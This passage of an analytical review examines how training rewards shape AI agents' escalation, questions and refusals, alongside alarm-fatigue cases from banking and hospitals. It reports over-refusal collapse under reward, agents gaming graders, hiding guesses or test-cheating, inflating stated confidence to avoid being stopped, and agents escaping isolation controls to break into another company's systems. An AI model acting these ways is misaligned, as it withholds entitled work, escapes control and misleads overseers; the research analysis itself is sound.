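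Lost alarms may be more common than the low percentages suggest, because a reader can identify withheld information only if the record shows that the agent had it. A subagent that silently picks one of two requirements may leave no trace of having noticed the other. The study also used older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Later studies have applied the same categories to other systems, with varying results. Sowietzki and colleagues found ignored input far more often than Cemri and colleagues had, at 17.3% across their experiments. Human checkers confirmed that relevant advice had reached the agent in these cases. The difference may be due more to the systems than to the models, since an agent can ignore advice only if it receives some.

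*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 attempts to diagnose computer outages. It lists not asking for clarification as a major cause of failure for smaller models, but gives no percentage.

MAST also leaves out many ordinary problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, were of types missing from MAST. But it also found that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which matters most for a subagent's alarm.

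### Handing over without speaking up

A separate program could watch a model work and call for help on its behalf. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) describes this setup mathematically. While a junior model writes an answer, the program estimates the probability that the answer will be correct, and can hand the task to a stronger, senior model.

Let b be the junior's probability of success and q the senior's. A wrong answer costs L, a handover costs H, and letting the junior finish costs R in computing. Handing over has an expected cost of H + (1 − q) × L, while finishing costs R + (1 − b) × L. Handing over is cheaper when

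b < q − H/L + R/L

In Shaikh's simulation, the senior is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for a handover. When the junior has finished writing, R is zero, so the program should hand over if b is below 0.75, meaning that the junior has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If the handover penalty were 0.30, that threshold would rise to 40%. This is the worker's rule with an added allowance for the chance that the person she calls can't fix the bolt either.

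This formula covers only two choices, handing over now or letting the junior finish. The program can also wait for more evidence, and in the simulation waiting carried little penalty. The best policy handed over early only if the chance of success was below about 2–8%, then applied the 75% standard at the end. The simpler rule handed over 62% of tasks at the first word or word fragment, when it had almost no evidence.

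The program's decisions depend on the estimate of b, which is well calibrated if, for example, the junior is right in three-quarters of the cases where the estimate is 75%. Shaikh proves that, if the program uses the formula above, bad estimates increase the average loss by at most L times their average error. When he made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37% even though more errors were going undetected. A subagent that fails to detect a contradiction creates the same problem, because nothing in its work looks uncertain.

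Shaikh's small test on real models used one pair, a junior with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior with seven billion, on 257 short programming tasks. The junior alone solved 62.3% and the senior alone 80.9%. With handovers on 37% of the tasks, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the junior would have alone. But the larger model uses more compute per token, so the handovers may still have increased total compute.

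The estimate of success was only moderately good. Given one task the junior had solved and one it had failed, it would rank the solved one higher about 76% of the time. The test also used a single fixed threshold, so it didn't cover the policy of waiting for evidence, which is the main point of the mathematics.

The program calculated its estimate from the probabilities the junior gave to each word it wrote. The junior never reported a problem, so the test provides little evidence about whether models will speak up. A stronger model doesn't always help either, since the senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the junior failed. A senior model may be better at noticing that two requirements contradict each other, but it still can't know which one the user wants.

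### Subagents that have been trained

There is very little direct evidence about how training affects what subagents report. The studies of summaries and debates mostly concern what already-trained models do, and none of the experiments described above trained a subagent on finished tasks and then counted the problems it reported to its orchestrator. SWE-Protégé, a 2026 project that Sowietzki and colleagues describe, comes closer by training a small programming agent to recognize when it needs a stronger model's help and to act on the reply. Neither this nor the training that Trinh and colleagues tried shows whether ordinary training teaches agents not to ask for help.

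Sowietzki and colleagues' own controller did learn from reward. It received 1 for a solved task, minus a small penalty for each consultation. When the researchers raised the penalty fivefold, the controller consulted the adviser 1.55 times per software repair task instead of 2.78, and the share of tasks solved fell from 48% to 29%. They calculated the new policies from the same recorded runs instead of training again for each penalty.

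The threshold rule predicts this, but the controller was a table of 24 situations, and the language models learned nothing. The table defaulted to silence in any situation that had not come up in training.

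## What false alarms cost, and why they cannot be free

If an organization stopped penalizing false alarms, somebody would still have to answer them. People who answer too many may respond slowly to a real one, or not at all. Bank regulators, hospitals and developers of AI agents have all faced this problem.

### Banks that report too much

Banks have to tell the authorities about transfers that look like money laundering. Failing to report one can bring a large fine, while reporting an innocent customer takes the bank little more than filling in a form. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows mathematically how heavy fines can lead banks to report so many transfers that investigators can no longer tell which ones the banks really suspect.

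In the model, a bank can pay to examine transfers for imperfect evidence of whether they are laundering. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows about a customer. They fine the bank if they prove laundering that it didn't report.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank judges 90% of transfers correctly, so it flags 18 of the 20 along with 98 of the 980 innocent transfers. Examining a transfer costs $10 and reporting one costs $100. Investigators uncover 1% of unreported laundering. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning comes from Takáts.

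Examining all 1,000 transfers and reporting the 116 flagged ones costs the bank $21,600. This avoids a 1% chance of a fine on each of 18 transfers, or 0.18 of a fine on average, so it is worthwhile only if the fine is at least $120,000. Reporting the other 884 transfers as well would cost another $88,400 and avoid only 0.02 more of a fine, because two of them are laundering. If the fine is above $4.42 million, the bank reports those transfers too.

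Investigators then have 1,000 reports, of which 2% concern laundering, so using them is no better than choosing transfers at random. If the bank filed only the 116 reports, about 16% would concern laundering. The model assumes that investigators weigh the value of a prosecution against its cost. Under that assumption, they uncover about 12 of the 20 cases when the bank reports selectively, but only about two when it reports everything. They would also uncover about two if the bank reported nothing, which would take it less effort.

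Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $1. The bank will now examine transfers only if the fine is at least $56,200, but it will report all of them if the fine is above $44,200, so no fine can make it report selectively. A $99 fee per report would restore the original range of workable fines.

The fee applies to justified reports as well as false alarms, because every report makes the others harder to notice. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to affect whether a bank files a report.

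American figures in the paper's 2006 version fit the theory. Fines imposed by the agency that collects the reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004, more than twice as fast as in the late 1990s, yet money-laundering prosecutions had peaked in 1999. But these are national totals, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in investigators' priorities.

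Pressure to report doesn't always make reports worse. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. The model predicts this result if the pressure had previously been too weak. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that in most countries reporting rose and the quality of information fell, but that the Netherlands avoided this problem.

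### People who hear too many alarms

False alarms may also lead to deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

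The analysis controlled for other influences on casualties, but areas with many false warnings may still differ in ways it did not account for. Other studies of whether people respond less after false warnings have had mixed results.

Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had roughly equal effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. If that still held after 2011, when detection and false alarms both fell, those declines may have made little difference to casualties.

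Bedside monitors raise most hospital alarms. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, a study of four adult intensive care units, cites earlier research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false. Nurses had to respond to an average of 150–400 alarms per patient per day, and they sometimes ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. US regulators have attributed deaths to this "alarm fatigue". At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear 150–400 alarms in a 12-hour shift. If each took a minute, responding would take two and a half to nearly seven hours.

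Estimates of the share of alarms that are false vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. But a valid alarm may still require nothing of the nurse, as when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds.

Nurses can sometimes cope with the number of alarms. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes earlier work in a neonatal unit with private rooms, where safe monitoring was challenging but feasible. Alarms there repeated if the baby's condition lasted 45 seconds and no nurse had responded, which happened infrequently.

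A hospital can raise a monitor's alarm threshold without intimidating anyone, because the monitor is a machine. The harm done by its false alarms therefore shows that false alarms are harmful even when no one risks blame for raising them.

The threshold rule should include this harm. In the earlier example, a needless stop cost the plant 1 unit and a missed bad bolt cost it 50, so its threshold was about 2%. Suppose every 20 needless stops also led a team leader to ignore one real call. Each needless stop would then cost 3.5 units, and the plant's threshold would rise to about 6.5%, still far below the blamed worker's 71%.

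### An agent that refused everything

Training can make an agent give up too readily. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model could also refuse by replying "not enough information". They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tried several fixed rewards for refusing.

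| How training began | Reward for refusing | Questions refused | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% |
| After imitating successful searches | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| After imitating successful searches | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| After imitating successful searches | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% |

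Even a reward of 0.05 for refusing can discourage an agent that has not yet learned to search, because its attempts may rarely succeed. If it answers correctly less than one time in 20, refusing earns more than trying. Training then makes refusals more common, which leaves the agent fewer successes to learn from. It may never learn to answer half the questions, even if it could have. An agent that had first imitated a stronger model's searches answered about 53% correctly before reinforcement learning, so its attempts earned much more than 0.20 on average.

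GRPO can also magnify a small reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose refusing earns 0.05, and in a group of 16 attempts, four refuse and 12 give wrong answers. After normalization, each refusal scores +1.73, the same as if refusing earned 1. If one of the 12 answers had been right, each refusal would have scored −0.10.

A group without a success therefore increases refusal far more than a group with one success reduces it. With four refusals in every group, refusal would keep growing unless about 15% of the agent's answers were correct, which is three times the refusal reward. This calculation leaves out the researchers' separate reward for good citations.

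Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had worked for most of Shi and colleagues' maths models, but it was unreliable here. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while one that had first imitated successful searches refused only 2%.

To solve this, the researchers set the refusal reward separately for each question. They first trained an agent without a reward for refusing and measured p, its chance of answering each question correctly. They then set the refusal reward to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor of at most 1.

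If p is 30% and γ is 1, refusing earns 0.70, while answering earns 0.30 on average. If γ is 0.2, refusing earns only about 0.21, so answering is better. The researchers also lowered the refusal reward whenever the agent refused more often than expected, down to −1 if it refused everything.

With γ at 0.2, the agent trained from scratch refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly. When it answered, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the version with no refusal reward. The experiments used one fairly small model, and the method needs a previously trained agent to estimate p.

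### Limiting an agent's questions

Unlike a refusal, a question takes someone's time. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues tested limits on questions, which reduced the burden on simulated customers and left agents with most of their reward. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of the reward, so the share retained understates how much of the benefit of asking was lost. The next table also shows how much of that benefit remained.

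| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Reward lost, out of 100 points | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Whether to limit an agent's questions depends on how much users mind being interrupted. The questions agents asked after their third added only 1.8 reward points per unit of burden. A three-question limit therefore benefits only users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of burden.

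The best limit on questions also depends on the agent. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a unit of burden were worth three points, GPT-6 Astra would do best with two or three questions per task and GPT-4.1 with one.

Limits worked less well on research tasks in which the user held between two and 20 clues and revealed one per question. There, they cut the burden by about 16% but lowered performance by 3.1 points. On shopping tasks, even agents without a limit discovered only 31% of the customer's hidden requirements. Those agents needed to ask about more of the requirements, which a limit can't make them do.

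A limit also treats every optional question alike. An agent that has used its only question on a time zone can't then ask whether to delete a customer's old orders. The researchers reduced this danger by exempting confirmations that company policy required.

### A price and a reprimand

These cases support counting the cost of false alarms, but not blaming the people who raise them. A bank that pays a fee for each report knows the amount in advance and can still file a report it thinks is worthwhile. A reprimand depends on how the alarm turned out and on the supervisor's mood. It usually harms the worker far more than her false alarm harmed the plant, and it may leave her with a lasting reputation as a nuisance.

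Even a penalty equal to the plant's actual loss can be too high. If the plant replaced blame with a penalty of 1 unit for a needless stop, the amount it loses in production, the worker would still expect to lose only 2 units from a miss, because the plant rarely traces one back to her. Her threshold would fall from 71% to 33%, still far above the 2% the plant wants. The 1-unit penalty would lead to the right decision only if she also bore the full 50-unit loss from a bad bolt.

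The bank is in the opposite position, because a miss can cost it millions and a report costs it very little. A charge that would improve the bank's decisions would therefore make the worker's worse. A plant can still account for the cost of false alarms without passing it on to her. Toyota, for example, paid team leaders to answer calls and arranged the line so that most calls caused little lost production.

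### Whether the difference survives in training

In training, a penalty meant to reflect the harm a false alarm does and a penalty meant as punishment are both numbers subtracted from a score. An agent has no reputation to lose, and the same number produces the same update whether a developer chose it out of irritation or after careful measurement. Does the distinction still matter?

The size of the deduction for asking still matters, and so does any harm the rest of the score leaves out. Suppose a question takes up 2 points' worth of the user's time and the score deducts exactly that. A wrong guess does 50 points of harm, which the user's reply would always prevent. The agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 4% chance of being wrong. But if the training tests catch only one wrong guess in ten, a wrong guess loses the agent 5 points on average, and it will learn to ask only when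 that chance is above 40%. Like the worker whose misses nobody traces, the agent asks far too seldom, even though the deduction for asking is correct.

Whether blame is predictable should matter less in training than in an organization. If a supervisor gives a 25-unit reprimand for one false alarm in five, some workers may stop raising alarms after the first reprimand. Training averages over many attempts, so the same penalties should teach an agent much the same as a penalty of 5 for every false alarm, but only while the agent still escalates often enough to learn from the results.

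Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a limit on the average number of questions a coding model asked per task. During training, the penalty for each question rose when the model's average was above the limit and fell when it was below.

| Version of the model | Questions per task | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.86 | 69% |
| Limit of 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68–72% |
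| Limit of 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 | 75–76% |
| Limit of 1 | 0.86–1.07 | 76–78% |

With a limit of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions and wrote better code than before training. With limits of 0 and 0.25, it did worse than the untrained model. So a moderate limit did no obvious harm, but trying to eliminate questions was counterproductive.

Training alone evidently helped the model write better code or choose better questions, and the penalty doesn't explain most of the improvement. With limits above 1, the penalty stayed close to zero and the model still improved. In one example, the task description was almost entirely missing. The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained version asked what the task was. The training runs were small, and repeating one with the same limit could change the result by several percentage points.

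A penalty stated in the instructions may have little effect on a model that has not been trained to take it into account. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven models took a multiple-choice test. They earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost points if they consulted an expert. At the largest penalty, a model that consulted the expert and got the right answer still scored less than if it had guessed wrong without consulting the expert. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

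In four of the seven, adding a small charge for waiting made consulting the expert more common, by 12 to 14 percentage points. Saying that the expert would reply after zero seconds also made it more common in five of the seven. Mentioning a wait may have drawn attention to the option of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) reports similar insensitivity in models for robots. One model asked in every case, whatever the charge, while another asked in only 19–29% of cases, even when the charge was low and asking was the better choice.

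After further training, the question-answering models lost 59–87% fewer points through poor decisions. But they also became less consistent across situations in which consulting the expert was equally worthwhile, such as when a more accurate expert charged correspondingly more. They had learned to respond to the price without reliably weighing it against the benefit.

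## Rewards and rules that keep a channel in use

Training can also make agents escalate more. Developers have rewarded agents for asking good questions, penalized wrong answers more than "I don't know", scored how accurately a model states its confidence, and given credit for stopping when a task is broken. Agents can exploit most of these rewards. None of the experiments below started with an agent that earlier training had stopped from escalating. The rewards differ in how they treat a false alarm, which Graban's good team would count as a good catch.

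### Paying for questions that find an obstacle

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on HiL-Bench, their test with obstacles planted in every task. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or asked about an obstacle it had already resolved. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the obstacles it had found.

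Suppose a task has four obstacles. An agent that asks five questions and finds three obstacles earns 0.9 for the three useful questions, loses 0.2 for the other two and gets 0.75 at the end, for a total of 1.45. An agent that asks nothing gets 0. The over-asking agent described at the start, which needed fifty questions to resolve four of five obstacles, would get −2.6.

With four obstacles, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 1/4, or 0.55. A question is worth asking if its chance of finding one is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.55), or about 15%. An agent that asked at exactly that threshold would break even on average, even though more than five in six of its questions would find nothing new.

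After training, the agent's questions were more often relevant, and it found more of the obstacles and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming tasks, and vice versa, though less than training on the same kind of task did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a general skill of recognizing what it can't work out for itself. A mere habit of asking more would also carry over between tasks, but it wouldn't explain why the questions were more often relevant.

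The paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart. The tests used only 30 tasks of each kind, so one extra solved task moves the result by 3.3 percentage points. The share of obstacles found is a steadier measure, since 30 tasks contain more than 100 obstacles on average.

The training score did not include the program itself, so an agent could have earned full marks by asking about all four obstacles and then writing no code. This agent completed more tasks anyway, presumably because it now asked for the information it had been missing. Over a longer training run, a developer would probably want to reward the finished program too.

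A catch-all question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" wouldn't have worked as a trick, because the model that answers questions accepts only those about a specific gap and counts the rest as irrelevant. But when Trinh and colleagues compared that model with human judgements, it missed about 9% of the valid questions. In training, each such miss lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and leaves it without the answer it needed.

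A bigger weakness is that every task had at least three obstacles. The agent never saw a task with nothing missing, so it could not learn when to leave people alone, and the test could not measure how often it would bother them needlessly. Planting obstacles also takes a lot of work, since each task went through five or six rounds of human review.

### Paying by how much the reply helps

Li and colleagues trained a model to ask clarifying questions when a user's question about financial tables was ambiguous. They measured how useful each clarifying question was without using a list of obstacles. Their method, CIGAsk, uses a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged to estimate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, within fixed limits. If the reply raises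 the probability from 20% to 60%, the ratio is three and the reward is about 0.33.

In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later tax), and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. When a model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, which adds little information. If the model instead asks which period the user means, the user gives the year and the model answers correctly.

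A second reward covers whether the model asks at all. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Li and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together.

| Reward added to the score for the final answer | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Final answer score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
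| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| For useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| For asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The results in the last row would mean a lot of false alarms, because only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the fully trained model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. Whether that is too many depends on how much users mind being asked. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, the model asked only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

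A smaller version, with three billion parameters, was rewarded for asking at the right time but not for the usefulness of the reply. It learned to ask about as often as the version with both rewards, but the answers it gave after asking scored close to zero.

Some versions also wrote the user's reply themselves and continued without waiting for a real one. Failed questions were mostly ones answered this way or restatements that asked nothing, and they became about twice as common without the reward for asking at the right time.

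The unchanged copy also mattered. When the model in training judged the value of its own questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests and its answers scored 0.607, worse than with no added reward.

Of the experiments on questions, this one comes closest to reviving a silent channel. The model asked nothing at first, even though it had imitated about 1,300 example conversations that included questions. But neither reward helps if the model never asks in any of its attempts at a request, because even the deduction for failing to ask then applies to every attempt and cancels out. The result also depends on a cooperative simulated user and on labels marking the ambiguous requests, and an agent's real tasks don't come with such labels.

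### Deducting more for a wrong answer

Unlike a question, which needs somebody to answer it, "I don't know" can be a sensible final reply. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and the developer wants the model to answer only if it is more than t sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, proposes deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. This follows from the earlier rule for guessing in tests, that a deduction of w makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of w/(1 + w). Setting that confidence equal to t gives w = t/(1 − t).

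The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its own formula. A target of 90% amounts to an alarm threshold of 10%, since the model should decline to answer when it estimates more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the target, as some national exams do. If the target is secret, a bold model will win under a light deduction and a cautious one under a heavy deduction, so no model can be best in general. They also want this change in the popular tests that developers compete on, not just in special tests of honesty. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which grades agents' software repairs.

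*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same rule with a deduction of 4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It tests commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and keeps the rule secret to measure how cautious they are as sold.

Rewarding "I don't know" can have the same effect as penalizing wrong answers more heavily. The instructions in *I-CALM* (2026) give 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Subtracting 0.4 from all three scores leaves 0.6, 0 and −1.4, which favours the same choices. A developer who dislikes rewarding a model for not answering can therefore get the same threshold by penalizing errors more heavily.

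The formula is simple, but the first attempt to train one model to follow many different targets failed. The model made about as many mistakes whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, answering "I don't know" six times and giving a wrong answer twice. With a target of 50%, each wrong answer gets −1. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, each "I don't know" scores +0.58 and each wrong answer −1.73. With a target of 90%, each wrong answer gets −9, but the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so the final scores are the same. The size of the deduction matters only when a group of attempts contains right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know",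 and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

To fix this, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. That change lets questions with a high target dominate the training, so they also gradually scaled down all the rewards for high targets. By the end of training, a target of 90% meant 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, which keeps the same threshold.

A four-billion-parameter model trained this way answered more selectively when its instructions set a higher accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. That was still about nine points short of the 90% target.

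The extra caution also reduced the number of right answers. Multiplying those averages suggests that, out of 100 questions, the model went from roughly 55 right and 26 wrong to about 41 right and 10 wrong. Nearly half of the additional refusals were therefore false alarms. With a target of 90%, most of them were still good decisions, for the same reason that the worker was right to call about a bolt that was probably sound.

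A model could exploit this reward by declining everything, which guarantees a score of zero. The collapse into constant refusal happened under a reward with much the same effect. Larger penalties for errors also can't restore "I don't know" answers in a model that never gives them during training.

### Scoring the doubt itself

A model that must always state its confidence can't stay completely silent. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that 1 or 0 and its stated confidence.

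| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 90% confidence scores −0.27 on average, while one that states 30% scores 0.09. A model that states the true chance scores, on average, the square of that chance. It therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

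The logarithmic score, which forecasters often use, lacks this second property. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the squared gap does. If it were added to the reward for right answers, a model that gave its best answer and accurately reported a 30% chance of being right would score −0.31 on average. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. This would be true whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right, but it is never true with the squared gap.

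Damani and colleagues trained the model on questions that needed facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many of them. The model therefore often lacked information it needed, like the agent with an unspecified requirement. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. "Ranking" is the chance that the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

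| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% | 46 points |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% | 21 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the model's confidence became far more realistic, but it was still off by 21 points on average on subjects the model hadn't trained on. The ranking figure matters more for escalation. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence wouldn't show which answers to check. With a ranking figure of 69%, the stated confidence helps people choose which answers to check, but it isn't reliable for any single answer.

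The untrained model was also badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 53 points, so this training can evidently correct overconfidence. It has an advantage over rewarding questions because even a model that always reports 95% confidence produces a number to score on every attempt.

But a stated doubt isn't an escalation until someone acts on it. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* calls a model that claims 95% confidence and is right half the time more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users get no signal that they should seek a second opinion. A developer could use stated confidence as an alarm by choosing a threshold, say 70%, and stopping the agent whenever it reports less. The agent would then supply only the estimate. But if later training gave no reward for tasks stopped this way, the agent would learn to claim 71%. Levitt and Snyder's employee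 has the same reason to exaggerate when an honest report would get his project canceled and lose him the bonus.

### Credit for stopping

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes, including that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some agents tried increasingly risky methods as they put in more effort.

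OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when necessary. By contrast, the option to flag a task for a human made stopping easier for GPT-5 and o3 but did not reward them for it. OpenAI gave no results for the graders. The word "expanding" suggests it had some before the incident, and they may have covered too few tasks to prevent it.

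A grader that rewards correct stops could still teach an agent to stop too often. Suppose stopping earns 1 if the task is broken and 0 if it is sound, while pressing on earns 1 only if the agent completes a sound task. An agent that completes 30% of sound tasks maximizes its expected score by stopping whenever it sees more than a 23% chance that the task is broken. If the task is so hard that the agent would complete only 2% of sound ones, the threshold falls to 2%. The agent would learn to call almost every very hard task broken, because it would have little chance of completing the task even if it were sound.

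If the developer deducts a point for stopping on a sound task, the threshold for stopping on the hardest tasks rises to just over 50%, and the agent will keep quiet about many tasks that are broken. If the deduction is a quarter of a point, the threshold is about 21%. A small penalty for false alarms can therefore discourage an agent from giving up too easily, but a full point brings back the problem of the worker who fears blame.

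All this assumes that the grader knows which tasks are broken. A developer can make sure of this by breaking tasks deliberately, much as Shi and colleagues added unanswerable maths problems. Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved may be impossible, while others may just be too hard for now, and OpenAI acknowledges that some tasks in the test may have no known solution. A grader could hardly judge whether an agent is right to say that such a task can't be done.

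Liang and colleagues rewarded their model for justifying its refusals. When a question was unanswerable, "I don't know" alone earned 0.3, and only a reply that also identified what was missing earned the full point. A second model checked the explanation. This reduces the reward for a blanket "I don't know", but also for an agent with a justified suspicion that it can't put into words. The 62% threshold worked out earlier for this reward applies if the model can explain what is missing. If it can't, the threshold rises to 84%. Employees who believe they need solid data before raising a problem apply much the same rule to themselves.

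### Keeping the report out of the verdict

An agent can also admit a guess after finishing its work. Suppose it picks one of the two requirements about administrators, passes the tests and says in its report that it guessed. A grader who reads the report might mark the whole job down, and an agent that left out the guess would then score higher. To avoid this, the developer could grade the program without looking at the report, and grade the report only on whether it is true. If a passing program earns 1 point and a true report earns 0.5, admitting the guess adds half a point whether or not the program passes.

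Adding the two scores together would still mix the quality of the work with the honesty of the report. An agent that fails and admits it gets 0.5, while one that succeeds but hides a guess gets 1. Since basic GRPO gives the whole attempt one score, the honest report would become less likely along with the failed work. The developer could avoid this by scoring the words of the report separately from the work. Li and colleagues did something similar. When a question drew a useful reply, they applied the reward to the question itself.

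Denmark's immunity for pilots and controllers and the Dutch protection for mandatory reports work on the same principle. Under both, people no longer make things worse for themselves by admitting a mistake, but anyone who finds the mistake by other means can still act on it.

The comparison fails in at least one important respect, because an agent that cheats on a test gains from it. A controller gains nothing by letting two aircraft get too close, so immunity doesn't tempt him to do it again. If an agent writes the expected outputs into its program and then admits it, it earns 1.5 points, while an agent that tries honestly, fails and says so earns 0.5. Dutch law deals with this by excluding intentional acts and gross negligence from immunity. If the developer did the same and took back the point for cheating, an agent that admitted cheating would lose 1 point and gain only 0.5, so it would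 learn to keep quiet. The developer could instead leave the score alone and use the admission to repair the faulty test, so that no agent earns that point next time, whether or not it admits anything.

Trust can matter for models as well as for controllers. A controller must believe the promise of immunity before he acts on it. A training score changes a model's behaviour whatever the model believes, but models can also reason about how they will be graded, and they can be wrong. OpenAI found that in July many agents kept working for days after they had the answer, because they wrongly thought the grader also checked how they had found it. Similarly, an agent that wrongly suspected its graders of reading its admissions might hide its guesses.

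An admission also comes after the work is done. That may be soon enough for a choice about administrators, because the user can still change the program, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a customer's records.

### What happens to the unnecessary alarm

The table compares what an unnecessary alarm costs the agent under each reward.

| Reward | Unnecessary alarm | Effect on the agent's score |
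|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | A question that finds no obstacle | Loses 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | A question about a clear request | Loses 0.3, apart from any reward for a helpful reply |
| He and colleagues | "I don't know" when it would have been right | No deduction, but it gives up the points for a right answer |
| Damani and colleagues | 30% confidence in a right answer | 0.48 less than with 90% confidence |
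| Liang and colleagues | "I don't know" to an answerable question | Loses 1, while a wrong answer loses nothing |
| OpenAI | Stopping on a sound task | Not stated |

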